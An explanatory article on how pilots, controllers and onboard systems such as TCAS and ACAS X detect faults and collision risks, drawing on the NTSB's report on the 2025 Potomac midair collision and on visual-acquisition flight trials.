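# Detecting danger in flight: how pilots and automated systems notice faults and collision risks, and who may override whom

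## What has to be detected in flight, and whose job is it?

Detecting danger in flight means noticing that a flight is no longer normal while there is still time to correct it. On an airliner, two pilots watch the instruments and look out of the windows, controllers on the ground follow the traffic by radar and radio, and equipment on board compares sensor readings and sounds warnings. A light aircraft may carry hardly any of that equipment, and a drone has no pilot on board to look out.

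### Two kinds of danger

Some dangers lie outside the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, calls it a conflict when an aircraft may come closer to a hazard than the minimum separation. The hazards ICAO lists are other aircraft, terrain, weather, wake turbulence (the swirling air behind another aircraft), incompatible activity in the same airspace and, for an aircraft on the ground, vehicles and other obstructions. Two aircraft with no defects and careful crews can still be on course to hit each other.

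Other dangers arise in the aircraft or its automation, as when a sensor fails, a control surface jams or an autopilot steers to the wrong place. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of transport aeroplanes, defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended, including malfunction as well as loss of function. Malfunction is usually harder to detect, because a blank instrument is easy to spot but one showing a plausible wrong figure appears to be working. Automation can also go wrong with no part broken, when the pilot has selected one mode and believes another is active. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) attributes some of these problems to manufacturers' choices, which have left certain aircraft with mode selection and alerting that pilots struggle to manage.

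Detecting a conflict requires information about the world outside the aircraft, while detecting a fault requires a second source of information on board, such as another sensor, a calculation, or a pilot's sense that the readings are inconsistent.

### Holding a path and noticing that it is wrong

An airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet, and its autopilot is holding that altitude, which the crew selected. Many times a second, the autopilot subtracts the measured altitude from the selected one and moves the controls to bring the difference to zero. If another aircraft climbs towards the same altitude on a crossing track, the difference is still zero, so the autopilot keeps holding the altitude. If the altitude sensor starts to read 300 feet too high, the autopilot takes the aircraft down to a true altitude of 34,700 feet, where the difference is zero again.

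In both cases the autopilot has done its job perfectly, probably more smoothly than a person would have. But its calculations don't include the other aircraft or whether the sensor is accurate. Checking for either problem is a separate task that somebody has to assign, so knowing that an aircraft was on autopilot doesn't tell us who was looking for traffic. For this reason, the FAA insists that designers automate particular tasks and not "the aircraft". It also distinguishes control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, which calculates and presents information to the crew.

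### From sensing to confirming

ICAO sets out four steps for keeping aircraft apart: detect the conflict from current positions and predicted paths, work out a solution, communicate it and start the manoeuvre, then monitor whether it worked. It helps to split detection into sensing and recognising, because a signal can arrive without anyone understanding what it means. Whoever does the detecting then has five steps to get through: sense, recognise, decide, act and confirm.

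A chain like this failed on the evening of 29 January 2025. PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. This account comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents.

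The helicopter crew had tablets that could have alerted them to the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots seldom watched the tablets when flying low on those routes, and their helmets could not receive the sound. When the controller first pointed out the jet, it was about 6.5 nautical miles away among the lights of several others, and the instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight without having positively identified it. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller correctly told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The instructor pilot then incorrectly reported the jet in sight again, and the controller approved.

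The same sequence applies to fault warnings. If a manufacturer's safety case relies on the crew to respond, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the warning appears in every relevant situation, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. A warning that comes too late for the aircraft to recover would meet only some of these conditions.

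### The layers against collision

ICAO divides the defences against collision into three layers. The first is strategic conflict management, which happens mostly before departure. Planners lay out airspace and routes and balance the traffic so that fewer aircraft come into conflict. The second is separation provision, which keeps aircraft at least a set minimum distance apart and is often the controller's job. The third is collision avoidance, which takes over once separation has broken down. On an airliner, this last layer consists of the pilots' lookout and TCAS, a system that interrogates nearby transponders and warns the crew. The NTSB describes the onboard system as a backup to the lookout, the right-of-way rules and the controller.

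ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a working paper on air traffic management (ATM), starts from the premise that any system of separation can fail. The last layer of protection has to work after that failure, so it must be kept apart from the rest and not depend on the components that have just failed. For example, a collision alarm that took its data from the controller's radar would stop working when the radar did.

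ICAO also excludes collision avoidance when planners calculate how safe their separation is. Some people had proposed to justify the cost of the equipment by letting aircraft fly closer together. Routine separation would then have relied partly on the alarm, leaving less protection when separation failed. Properly separated traffic should not set off the alarm, but sometimes it does. According to the NTSB, an aircraft that climbs or descends quickly and levels off 1,000 feet above or below another can trigger an avoidance instruction in the second aircraft, even though the two are properly separated.

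Two layers of detection that each miss one conflict in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand, but only if their misses are independent. The benefit of layering is easy to overrate because the second layer doesn't help when the same cause makes both miss a conflict.

Over the Potomac every layer gave way:

- The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the approach path of the jet's runway, with no procedure to keep the two kinds of traffic apart.
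- One controller was working the aeroplane and helicopter positions together under a high workload, and neither crew received a safety alert from the tower.
- TCAS pointed out the traffic to the jet's crew, but the jet was below the height at which the system tells pilots how to manoeuvre. The helicopter had no integrated collision alerting at all.
- The jet's crew, flying a demanding approach at night against city lights, detected the helicopter about one second before impact.

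These failures were linked. The tower relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports the other aircraft in sight and takes over the task of staying clear of it. The separation layer and the last layer therefore both depended on the helicopter crew's eyes, and both failed when one set of lights was misidentified. The NTSB lists this overreliance on visual separation among the probable causes, along with the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings.

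### The legal duty and the final authority

US law requires everyone who operates an aircraft to watch for other traffic and stay out of its way whenever the weather allows. This see-and-avoid rule is in *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules*, under title 14 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It applies under both visual and instrument flight rules, so a crew following a controller's directions in clear air still has to look out for other aircraft.

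The same section sets out who gives way. When two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one to the other's right has priority. Two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. An overtaking pilot passes on the right, and an aircraft in distress has priority over all others. A pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". The section doesn't define that phrase as a distance. A pilot can apply it by judgement, but an engineer automating the task needs a number. The FAA lists see-and-avoid among the traditional human tasks for which automation requirements are hard to define.

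A second regulation, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands. That includes the right-of-way rules, so a pilot who can only miss an oncoming aircraft by turning left may do so. The pilot must send a written report afterward if the FAA asks for one. The regulation does not cover what a flight control computer should do when a pilot's command exceeds the computer's limits, and much of the dispute over automation is about that question.

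### One in a billion

For transport aeroplanes, the FAA bases the permitted probability of a failure condition on the harm it would do. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all pitch control.

| Class | Typical effect | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ |
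| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a crew too burdened to be reliable | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

The last row gives the well-known target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA traces it to rough estimates by British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

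So the figure applies to each failure condition separately. It does not predict how often aircraft crash, and the FAA states that it is not an accident-rate goal. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, put the actual rate of fatal accidents in commercial flying within one to two orders of magnitude of 10⁻⁹. But that rate includes accidents from every cause, while 10⁻⁹ is the allowance for a single failure condition.

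Nobody can demonstrate such a number by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A catastrophe must therefore take at least two failures, so one that goes undetected can leave the aircraft a single further failure away from catastrophe.

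The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. One of its worked examples pairs two parts on a flight of 2.5 hours. The first part fails visibly at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its chance of failing on this flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but its failure is found only at a check every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 4 × 10⁻³. The chance that both have failed is therefore up to 10⁻⁹. If a warning revealed the second failure at once, only the 2.5 hours of the current flight would count, and the combined chance would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Leaving the second failure hidden makes the loss of both parts up to 400 times more likely.

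The FAA rejects the hidden version even though its probability is 10⁻⁹, because it wants no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a latent failure is present. For the pair to reach the target, the other failure must then have a probability of about 10⁻⁶ per hour. This strictness is recent, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 2024, acknowledges that earlier regulations did not prevent the certification of an aeroplane in which a latent failure plus one more could be catastrophic. It attributes some past accidents and incidents partly to weak standards for latent failures.

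Detecting a failure also lets the crew switch to a backup, change the plan or land early before a second failure occurs. A safety case can give the probability of hardware failures to nine decimal places, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may instead assume that the crew notices the failure and responds satisfactorily.

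### Who monitors whom

Someone or something has to watch for both kinds of danger, and there are three basic ways to arrange it.

A person can monitor the machine, as the pilot of an airliner on autopilot does. The FAA calls such automation "supervised", meaning that it performs the task while the pilot watches and can take over. The main advantage is that people can handle situations no designer foresaw. The FAA lists over-reliance on the automation and the loss of skills that pilots seldom practise as disadvantages.

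Automated systems can monitor the pilots. TCAS warns a crew that has missed approaching traffic, and envelope protection, a form of flight control logic, keeps the pilot's commands within safe limits of angle, speed and load. Automated monitoring isn't impaired by boredom, but it relies on assumptions its designers fixed years earlier. For example, TCAS gave flight 5342 no manoeuvre instructions because of an altitude limit meant to prevent nuisance alerts near the ground.

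A machine can also monitor itself, which becomes unavoidable as the pilot does less. The FAA uses the term alternative automation for a system that does a task without supervision while it is operating, though the pilot can still do the task at other times. In autonomous automation, the pilot cannot do the task at all, so the system has to identify the right behaviour in every possible condition. Valentin and colleagues study a case of this kind, a neural network that locates the runway in a camera image. They cite guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that identifies three things to monitor during operation, which are the model's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. They concentrate on the internal representation because the network can fail to find the features of a runway even when the image falls within the approved operating conditions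 and the output raises no alarm.

As with the layers of protection against collision, the difficulty with self-monitoring is that the monitor must not fail together with the thing it monitors. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that occurs in the path of a monitored signal and also makes the monitor ineffective.

One flight usually combines all of these. The crew watches the autopilot, TCAS backs up the crew's lookout, and the flight computers compare their own sensors, so who is in charge of detection depends on the task.

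## How reliably can a pilot see another aircraft on a collision course?

The see-and-avoid rule assumes that a pilot who looks out will see other aircraft. In a 1986 flight trial, pilots who had received no warning saw a light aircraft on a near-collision course in 36 of 64 encounters. In about half of those sightings, it was already less than a nautical mile away. Much of the difficulty is geometric and affects even careful pilots.

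### Why the dangerous aircraft looks still

If two aircraft flying straight at steady speeds are going to collide, each pilot sees the other aircraft in a constant direction as it approaches. An aircraft that first appears 40 degrees to the right and just below the horizon is still there a second before impact. An aircraft that is going to miss drifts across the windscreen instead.

This constant bearing makes the other aircraft harder to notice. In a 1991 review, *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, which the NTSB quotes at length, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau noted that people detect moving targets better than stationary ones. Pilots therefore tend to notice harmless traffic more easily, and could mistake an aircraft on a collision course for a speck on the windscreen.

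An aircraft on a collision course also appears to grow little at first. Its apparent width is roughly its real width divided by its distance. At a steady closing speed, distance is proportional to the time left, so the apparent width doubles each time the remaining time halves. It doubles once between 40 and 20 seconds before impact, and three times between four seconds and half a second. The other aircraft seems to hang motionless for a long time, then suddenly fills a window, which the FAA calls the blossom effect in its guidance to pilots.

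The cockpit's window posts also hide some parts of the view completely and leave others visible to only one eye. An aircraft on a collision course keeps a constant bearing, so if it starts out behind a post, it stays there unless the pilot moves. Even where the view is clear, the pilot has to point the small central area of sharp vision at the right patch of sky, and the Australian bureau warned that scanning is often unsystematic and can leave large areas unsearched. Haze reduces contrast, and a background of fields or cloud breaks up the aircraft's outline. A pilot who is busy with the radio or the landing also looks out less.

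### Twelve and a half seconds

Seeing another aircraft helps only if the pilot still has time to avoid it. The FAA estimates that it takes about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise the collision course, decide what to do and move the controls, and for the aircraft to respond.

Suppose two aircraft meet head-on at 250 knots each, closing at 500 knots. If a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to avoid a collision, the other aircraft must be seen at least 1.7 nautical miles away. At that distance, a fuselage 1.5 metres wide spans about 1.6 arcminutes. Normal eyesight can just separate details about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart. The fuselage spans one arcminute 20 seconds before impact, so the pilot has 7.5 seconds in which it is both big enough to make out and far enough away to avoid. One second before impact it spans 20 arcminutes, about two thirds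 of the width of the full moon.

The example understates how visible an aircraft can be. Wings are wider than a fuselage, sunlight can flash off them, and lights are visible from much farther away at night. Aircraft are also far easier to see when the closing speed is lower. At 120 knots, the same fuselage spans nearly seven arcminutes 12.5 seconds before collision.

### What unwarned pilots see

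Flight tests can measure how often real pilots spot the target in time. *Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) describes one that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran for the FAA. The laboratory recruited 24 pilots without revealing the test's purpose; its notice called it a study of workload. Each pilot flew a single-engine Beech Bonanza across country for about 45 minutes, with a safety pilot in the other seat. Three times per flight, a twin-engine Cessna 421 flew toward the Bonanza and passed 500 feet above or below it, with as little sideways offset as its crew could manage. Calling out any traffic was one of several tasks the pilots were given. Only two pilots realized that the Cessna was part of the test, and neither did so before the third pass.

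The median distance of the 36 sightings was 0.99 nautical miles, and the longest was 2.9. So in about seven out of ten encounters, the pilot had not yet seen the Cessna when it was a mile away. At 240 knots, a fairly typical closing speed in the trial, two aircraft close that mile in 15 seconds. Andrews thought the results were close overall to what pilots can readily achieve in ordinary flying, although the safety pilot's presence might have made some pilots more attentive than usual and the unfamiliar aircraft might have distracted others.

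He used them to calibrate a model in which sighting is a matter of luck that improves as the target grows. The chance per second of seeing the other aircraft is

λ = β × (A ÷ r²) × e^(−2.996 r/R)

Here A is the area the aircraft presents to the viewer, r is its distance and R is the visibility. A ÷ r² is the share of the view the aircraft fills. The last factor reduces the contrast with distance, to 5% for an aircraft at the limit of visibility. β describes how effectively the pilot searches and can be measured only in flight tests. For unwarned pilots, it was 17,000 per steradian (the unit of solid angle) per second. An unwarned pilot therefore has a 3.2% chance in any one second of seeing a target of 70 square feet one mile away in clear air.

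Adding up these chances over the whole approach gives the probability that the pilot has seen the aircraft by a certain moment. In perfectly clear air, with closing speed V and time t left before impact, it is

P = 1 − e^(−βA ÷ (V²t))

At a given time before collision, the area an aircraft covers in the pilot's view is inversely proportional to the square of its closing speed. If the same aircraft closes twice as fast, it is twice as far away and covers a quarter as much of the view.

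Andrews (1984) had already applied the model to pilots who get help from TCAS. The TCAS flight tests gave a β of about 140,000, which means that one second of searching after a traffic alert is as effective as about eight seconds without an alert. The table gives the model's predictions for a 70-square-foot target. The last column uses the higher β from 42 seconds before impact onwards.

| Closing speed | Visibility | Seen with 24 s left, no alert | Seen with 12 s left, no alert | Seen with 12 s left, alert at 42 s |
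|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 20 nautical miles | 55% | 85% | over 99% |
| 240 knots | 20 nautical miles | 13% | 33% | 95% |
| 240 knots | 10 nautical miles | 9% | 27% | 91% |
| 360 knots | 20 nautical miles | 4% | 14% | 69% |

An unwarned pilot has a decent chance of seeing slow traffic but a poor chance of seeing anything faster. An alert greatly improves those chances, at least in a model that counts only failures to see the target and does not account for a pilot who sees the wrong aircraft.

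### Newer trials, with eye tracking

Amerson, Ryker, White and colleagues (2024) studied the question again in *A65 – Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* for the FAA, which wants to know how good a drone's sensors must be to match a human lookout. They tested 78 pilots in Mississippi, mostly students, with a median of 180 hours in simple single-engine aircraft. The pilots again believed the study was about workload. This time they wore eye-tracking glasses and encountered three different aircraft.

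| Other aircraft | Encounter | Seen | Average distance when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aeroplane | Overtaking it | 55 of 60 | 1.35 nautical miles |
| Helicopter | Overtaking it | 15 of 33 | 0.77 |
| Helicopter | Head-on | 6 of 24 | 0.45 |
| Helicopter | Crossing from the left | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Helicopter | Crossing from the right | 4 of 11 | 1.02 |
| Drone with an 18-foot wingspan | Overtaking it | 22 of 50 | 0.34 |

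The good result in the first row comes from the easiest case. The pilots approached the other aeroplane from behind, closing at an average of 43 knots, so it stayed in view for a long time, and they looked down on a white wing against the ground. The helicopter flew 500 feet lower in every encounter, and head-on it could be hidden under the nose. The difference between left and right is consistent with the seating, since the pilot sat on the left and the nose and instrument panel were in the way on the right. However, 11 encounters in each direction is a small sample.

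Paying extra attention didn't seem to help much. The 41 pilots who said they had watched for traffic more than usual were no more likely than the others to see the intruder. Eye tracking showed that pilots with fewer hours searched a narrow range of angles, while more experienced pilots searched much more of the windscreen. Amerson and colleagues want a study devoted to eye movements to measure such differences properly.

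They also refitted the model, adding their earlier trials to the aeroplane and helicopter encounters, and got a β of about 2,900. The 1986 figure was about six times higher, but the newer analysis counts a much wider field of view as searchable. This gives the pilot more opportunities to see the target in the model, so the same number of sightings produces a lower β. The difference is therefore not evidence that pilots have become worse at seeing other aircraft.

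Their simulations are more informative because they include what happens after a sighting. In one set, two Cessnas fly towards each other, and a pilot who sees the other aircraft waits 12 seconds and then makes an ordinary turn. A near midair collision occurs when the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If only one pilot tries to avoid the other, near midair collisions still happen 78% as often as they would with no lookout. If both try, this falls to 58%, close to 0.78 × 0.78, as expected if the two pilots' chances of failing are independent. Cutting the delay to three seconds lowers that to 33%. In these simulations, a faster reaction helps nearly as much as a second pilot looking out, and the two together help far more.

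Both trials took place in daytime and in ordinary cruising flight, so they are weak evidence of how well a busy crew would spot another aircraft at night over a city.

### Flight 5342 as each crew saw it

Each aircraft was almost continuously within the other's field of view for nearly three minutes before the collision over the Potomac. The NTSB determined this from flight recorder and radar data, combined with laser scans of cockpits from the same aircraft types. It recreated the views in a flight simulator program, then flew both types past the airport on moonless nights for comparison. The brightness of the simulated lights was inaccurate, so the study is better evidence of where each aircraft appeared in the windows than of how conspicuous it was.

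The helicopter's crew wore night vision goggles, which amplify faint light. The goggles generally make low flying at night safer because pilots can see cranes, towers and terrain. But their field of view is a circle only 40 degrees wide, and a distant aircraft looks like a dot with a soft halo. Investigators who tried similar goggles from a rooftop near the airport could see aircraft more than 16 miles away but found it hard to tell which one was nearest. An Army instructor told them that the brightest light was not necessarily the closest aircraft.

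In his first call, 1 minute 57 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter crew that a regional jet was just south of the Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet, circling to runway 33. Radio interference removed the word "circling". That word mattered because most aircraft landing towards the north came straight in from the south to runway 1. Only 5 to 7% of them used runway 33, whose approach crossed the helicopter's route from the southeast.

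The instructor pilot, in the right-hand seat, would have had to turn his head about 80 degrees to the right to look at the jet. He and the helicopter's structure blocked the other pilot's view of it. Five aircraft were lined up in that direction. The instructor answered almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB takes the speed of the reply as a sign that it was automatic. In the previous 47 seconds he had made a position report, coached the other pilot on her pedals, altitude and a turn, and pointed out a crane. Half a minute after that reply, he said of the controller, "He's got 'em stacked up tonight." He never showed the other pilot where the jet was, although the crew had discussed other traffic earlier in the flight.

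As the helicopter followed the bend in the river, the jet moved to the left side of the helicopter's windows. From 33 seconds before impact, the jet was outside the field of view of the instructor's goggles whenever he looked straight ahead. At 20 seconds before impact, the controller asked whether he had the jet in sight, but didn't say where to look. A call of "ten o'clock" would have directed his eyes to the left. The controller then gave an instruction to pass behind the jet, but the transmission was blocked.

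Fifteen seconds before the collision, the instructor again reported an aircraft in sight. The jet was 0.84 nautical miles away, about 38 degrees to his left and just above the lights of a hotel. Nine seconds later he told the other pilot to come left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking." The instruction makes sense if he was watching an aircraft bound for runway 1, since moving left would have taken them away from it. The NTSB calls this expectation bias, in which people look for what usually happens and overlook signs that something is different.

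From the jet, the helicopter appeared low in the windscreen and spanned less than one degree for most of the approach. The lights of Washington were behind it until about ten seconds before impact, when, in the simulation, it emerged against the dark river. By the FAA's estimate, the crew needed 12.5 seconds for a normal response, so by then it was too late for one. A crew already looking at that part of the river might have reacted faster, but these pilots were turning by hand onto the final approach at about 450 feet when TCAS called out traffic 19 seconds before impact. The recorders captured no discussion of the alert. The control column moved sharply back 1.3 seconds before the collision.

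The collision happened 278 feet above the river, on a route with a ceiling of 200 feet. The helicopter crew probably didn't know they were too high. Errors within the permitted tolerances could add up, and their altimeters were probably reading about 100 feet low. Investigators checked 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route, and 49% went above the ceiling at some point.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause first lists the FAA's failings and the reliance on visual separation, then the helicopter crew's failure to apply that separation effectively, the tower team's loss of awareness under heavy workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots understood altimeter error. Putting the crew second seems right, given how heavily the system relied on them to see other aircraft.

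### The case for looking out anyway

A pilot can see another aircraft whether or not it has a working transponder. TCAS detects only aircraft whose transponders reply to its signals, so it misses gliders and old light aircraft without one, as well as any aircraft whose transponder has failed. Until cameras or radar are used to detect these aircraft, the pilot's eyes are often the only sensor on board that can do so.

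The lookout is still worth keeping, because it also works well under the right conditions. Pilots in Mississippi found the slow aeroplane ahead of them 55 times out of 60, on average more than a mile away. Alerts help a lot, and the Australian bureau expected a call from a controller, or listening to other pilots on the radio, to help about as much as the automatic alerts that Andrews studied.

The Potomac collision complicates this argument, because both crews got an alert but lacked a usable direction. The helicopter crew was given a landmark with several lights near it, then asked a question that mentioned no position. The jet's recorder doesn't show whether the TCAS display gave its crew a bearing. An alert helps by shrinking the area a pilot has to search, but it helps much less if that area still contains five similar lights or if the pilot thinks the search is already over.

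The Australian bureau concluded in 1991 that unalerted see-and-avoid has a place only as a last resort at low closing speeds, and the later trials give little reason to revise that. After the collision, the NTSB did not ask the FAA to abolish visual separation, but asked for regular training in which controllers practise deciding when to use it, taking into account traffic, workload and the limits of the human eye.

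## How does a collision avoidance system recognise danger, and who carries out its advice?

TCAS detects danger from how quickly the distance to another aircraft is shrinking. It doesn't need good visibility or the controller's radar. But it only gives advice, which on most airliners a pilot has to carry out within seconds, sometimes while a controller is giving a different instruction.

### From a radio reply to a warning

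About once a second, TCAS transmits an interrogation, a radio signal to which the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The computer measures the delay before each reply, subtracts the transponder's processing time, and calculates the range from the remainder, since a radio signal takes about 12.4 microseconds to travel one nautical mile and back. It then calculates the closing speed from successive ranges. The reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude, and a directional antenna provides a rough bearing.

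TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau. With range r and closing speed v, it is

τ = r ÷ v

An aircraft 4 nautical miles away and closing at 480 knots has a tau of 30 seconds. At 120 knots, the same distance leaves two minutes. Time is a better trigger for an alert than distance because a crew needs roughly the same number of seconds to react at any speed.

The simple formula fails when two aircraft close slowly. If they are 1.2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, tau is 216 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified formula with a protection distance D:

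τ = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × v)

At cruising altitude, D is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory. This brings the slow pair's tau to about 35 seconds, just at the alerting threshold. The fast pair's tau barely changes, falling from 30 seconds to 28.

The aircraft must also be close in altitude or about to be. Suppose an aircraft 1,400 feet below another is climbing at 4,000 feet per minute. If it keeps climbing at that rate, it will reach the upper aircraft's altitude in 21 seconds. Its autopilot may be set to level off 1,000 feet below the upper aircraft, but TCAS has no access to that setting, so it can issue an advisory even when the two aircraft would have stayed properly separated.

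The thresholds grow with altitude:

| Own aircraft's height | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | D for a resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 feet above ground | 20 s | None | – |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 nautical miles |
| Up to 5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 |
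| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 |

A traffic advisory is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and a highlighted symbol on the display. Airlines train pilots to look for the other aircraft at this point, but not to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep a vertical rate. Coloured arcs on the vertical speed scale show which rates to avoid and which to fly. TCAS never advises a turn. According to the NTSB, it cannot measure bearing precisely enough to determine which way the other aircraft is travelling.

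The protection also depends on the other aircraft's equipment. A transponder that does not report altitude can trigger only a traffic advisory.

### Sending one aircraft up and the other down

TCAS chooses a resolution advisory by calculating the effects of a climb and a descent by its own aircraft. It assumes the pilot waits five seconds, then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of a g until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The computer selects the direction that gives more separation at closest approach, favouring one that doesn't cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. If the aircraft is already descending towards traffic, levelling off may be enough.

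If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers have to choose opposite directions. The first to choose "climb" sends the other a message over the transponder link that rules out climbing, and the second then advises a descent. Each airframe has a unique number, called its transponder address. If both computers choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice.

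With 25 seconds' notice, a pilot who responds as modelled climbs or descends about 460 feet. If both crews do this in opposite directions, two aircraft that started at the same altitude end up more than 900 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, the aircraft have only half that separation, and if one crew goes the wrong way, they may have none.

### ACAS X, or letting the costs choose the advice

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a large set of rules and adjusted them over decades. Changing a rule to fix one kind of encounter can make another worse. The designers of ACAS X instead described how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, then used a computer to calculate the best advice for every situation.

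The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which chance partly determines what happens next. It is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the situation arose. For the vertical advice in ACAS Xa, the main parts are:

- **States:** the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical rate, the time left before they are closest horizontally, and the advisory currently in force.
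- **Actions:** no advisory, or one of the instructions to climb, descend or limit a vertical rate.
- **Probabilities:** how likely each next state is, given that either aircraft may change its vertical rate and that pilots respond after varying delays.
- **Costs:** a very large cost for a near midair collision, and small ones for alerting, strengthening an advisory or reversing it.

The lowest expected cost from a state s is J(s), which satisfies the Bellman equation:

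J(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The equation adds the immediate cost to the average cost of what may follow, assuming the best choices later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a near midair collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours but will probably level off. Alerting now leaves a collision risk of 0.001, for a total expected penalty of 0.011. Staying silent has a 90% chance of no penalty and a 10% chance of leading to a state with an expected penalty of 0.015, so its expected penalty is only 0.0015, and silence is better. Some seconds later the aircraft is still climbing. An alert now leaves a collision risk of 0.005, for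 a total of 0.015. Staying silent has a 50% chance of leading to a state with an expected penalty of 0.04, because there is less room left, so its expected penalty is 0.02, and the alert is better. The equation is used in this way to weigh warning early against waiting for more information.

The computer solves the equation backwards, starting at the moment of closest approach, where it can directly identify which states are near midair collisions. From these it calculates the best action one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. Even a coarse grid of 40 altitude differences, 25 vertical rates for each aircraft and 40 time steps contains a million combinations, before counting the advisory in force. The computer does all this on the ground and stores the results in a table. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state, looks up the penalty for each possible action and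 selects the action with the lowest. Because measurements are uncertain, it considers several likely states and weights their penalties by probability.

The core table in ACAS X comes from solving a specified model and does not change with experience, so the NTSB's description of the system's models as based on machine learning can mislead. Engineers have separately compressed tables for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, into neural networks. An engineer can inspect any entry in the core table, although explaining its value may mean tracing many possible futures.

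ACAS X also uses ADS-B broadcasts, which contain another aircraft's position and velocity, and checks them against transponder replies. If the broadcast is invalid, it can still use the replies. In FAA simulations cited by the NTSB, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts than TCAS II, the version airliners carry. Improving both is impressive because making a rule-based system give fewer alerts usually means missing more real conflicts. But these results come from simulated encounters, and the optimisation is only as good as its model of pilots and traffic. Designers must also judge how heavily to penalise collisions and alerts. In the example above, a penalty of 1 for a near midair collision and 0.01 for an alert means accepting up to a hundred extra alerts to prevent one near midair collision.

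Nobody has yet tested the ACAS Xa collision avoidance system in airline service. RTCA, the US standards body for avionics, completed the ACAS Xa standard in 2018, but European regulators did not recognise it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they couldn't certify in Europe.

### Why the advice stops near the ground

TCAS gives less advice the closer an aircraft is to the ground. Below about 1,450 feet above the ground, it no longer tells a crew to descend faster, and below about 1,100 feet it no longer tells them to descend at all. It gives no resolution advisories below 900 feet when the aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. Spoken traffic advisories are also off below 400 feet when descending and below 600 feet when climbing, though a yellow "TRAFFIC" message still appears.

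Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the safety board, describes these limits as a compromise to avoid nuisance alerts. With the original, lower limits, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off caused resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now ignore most of that traffic, but nobody has adjusted the limits.

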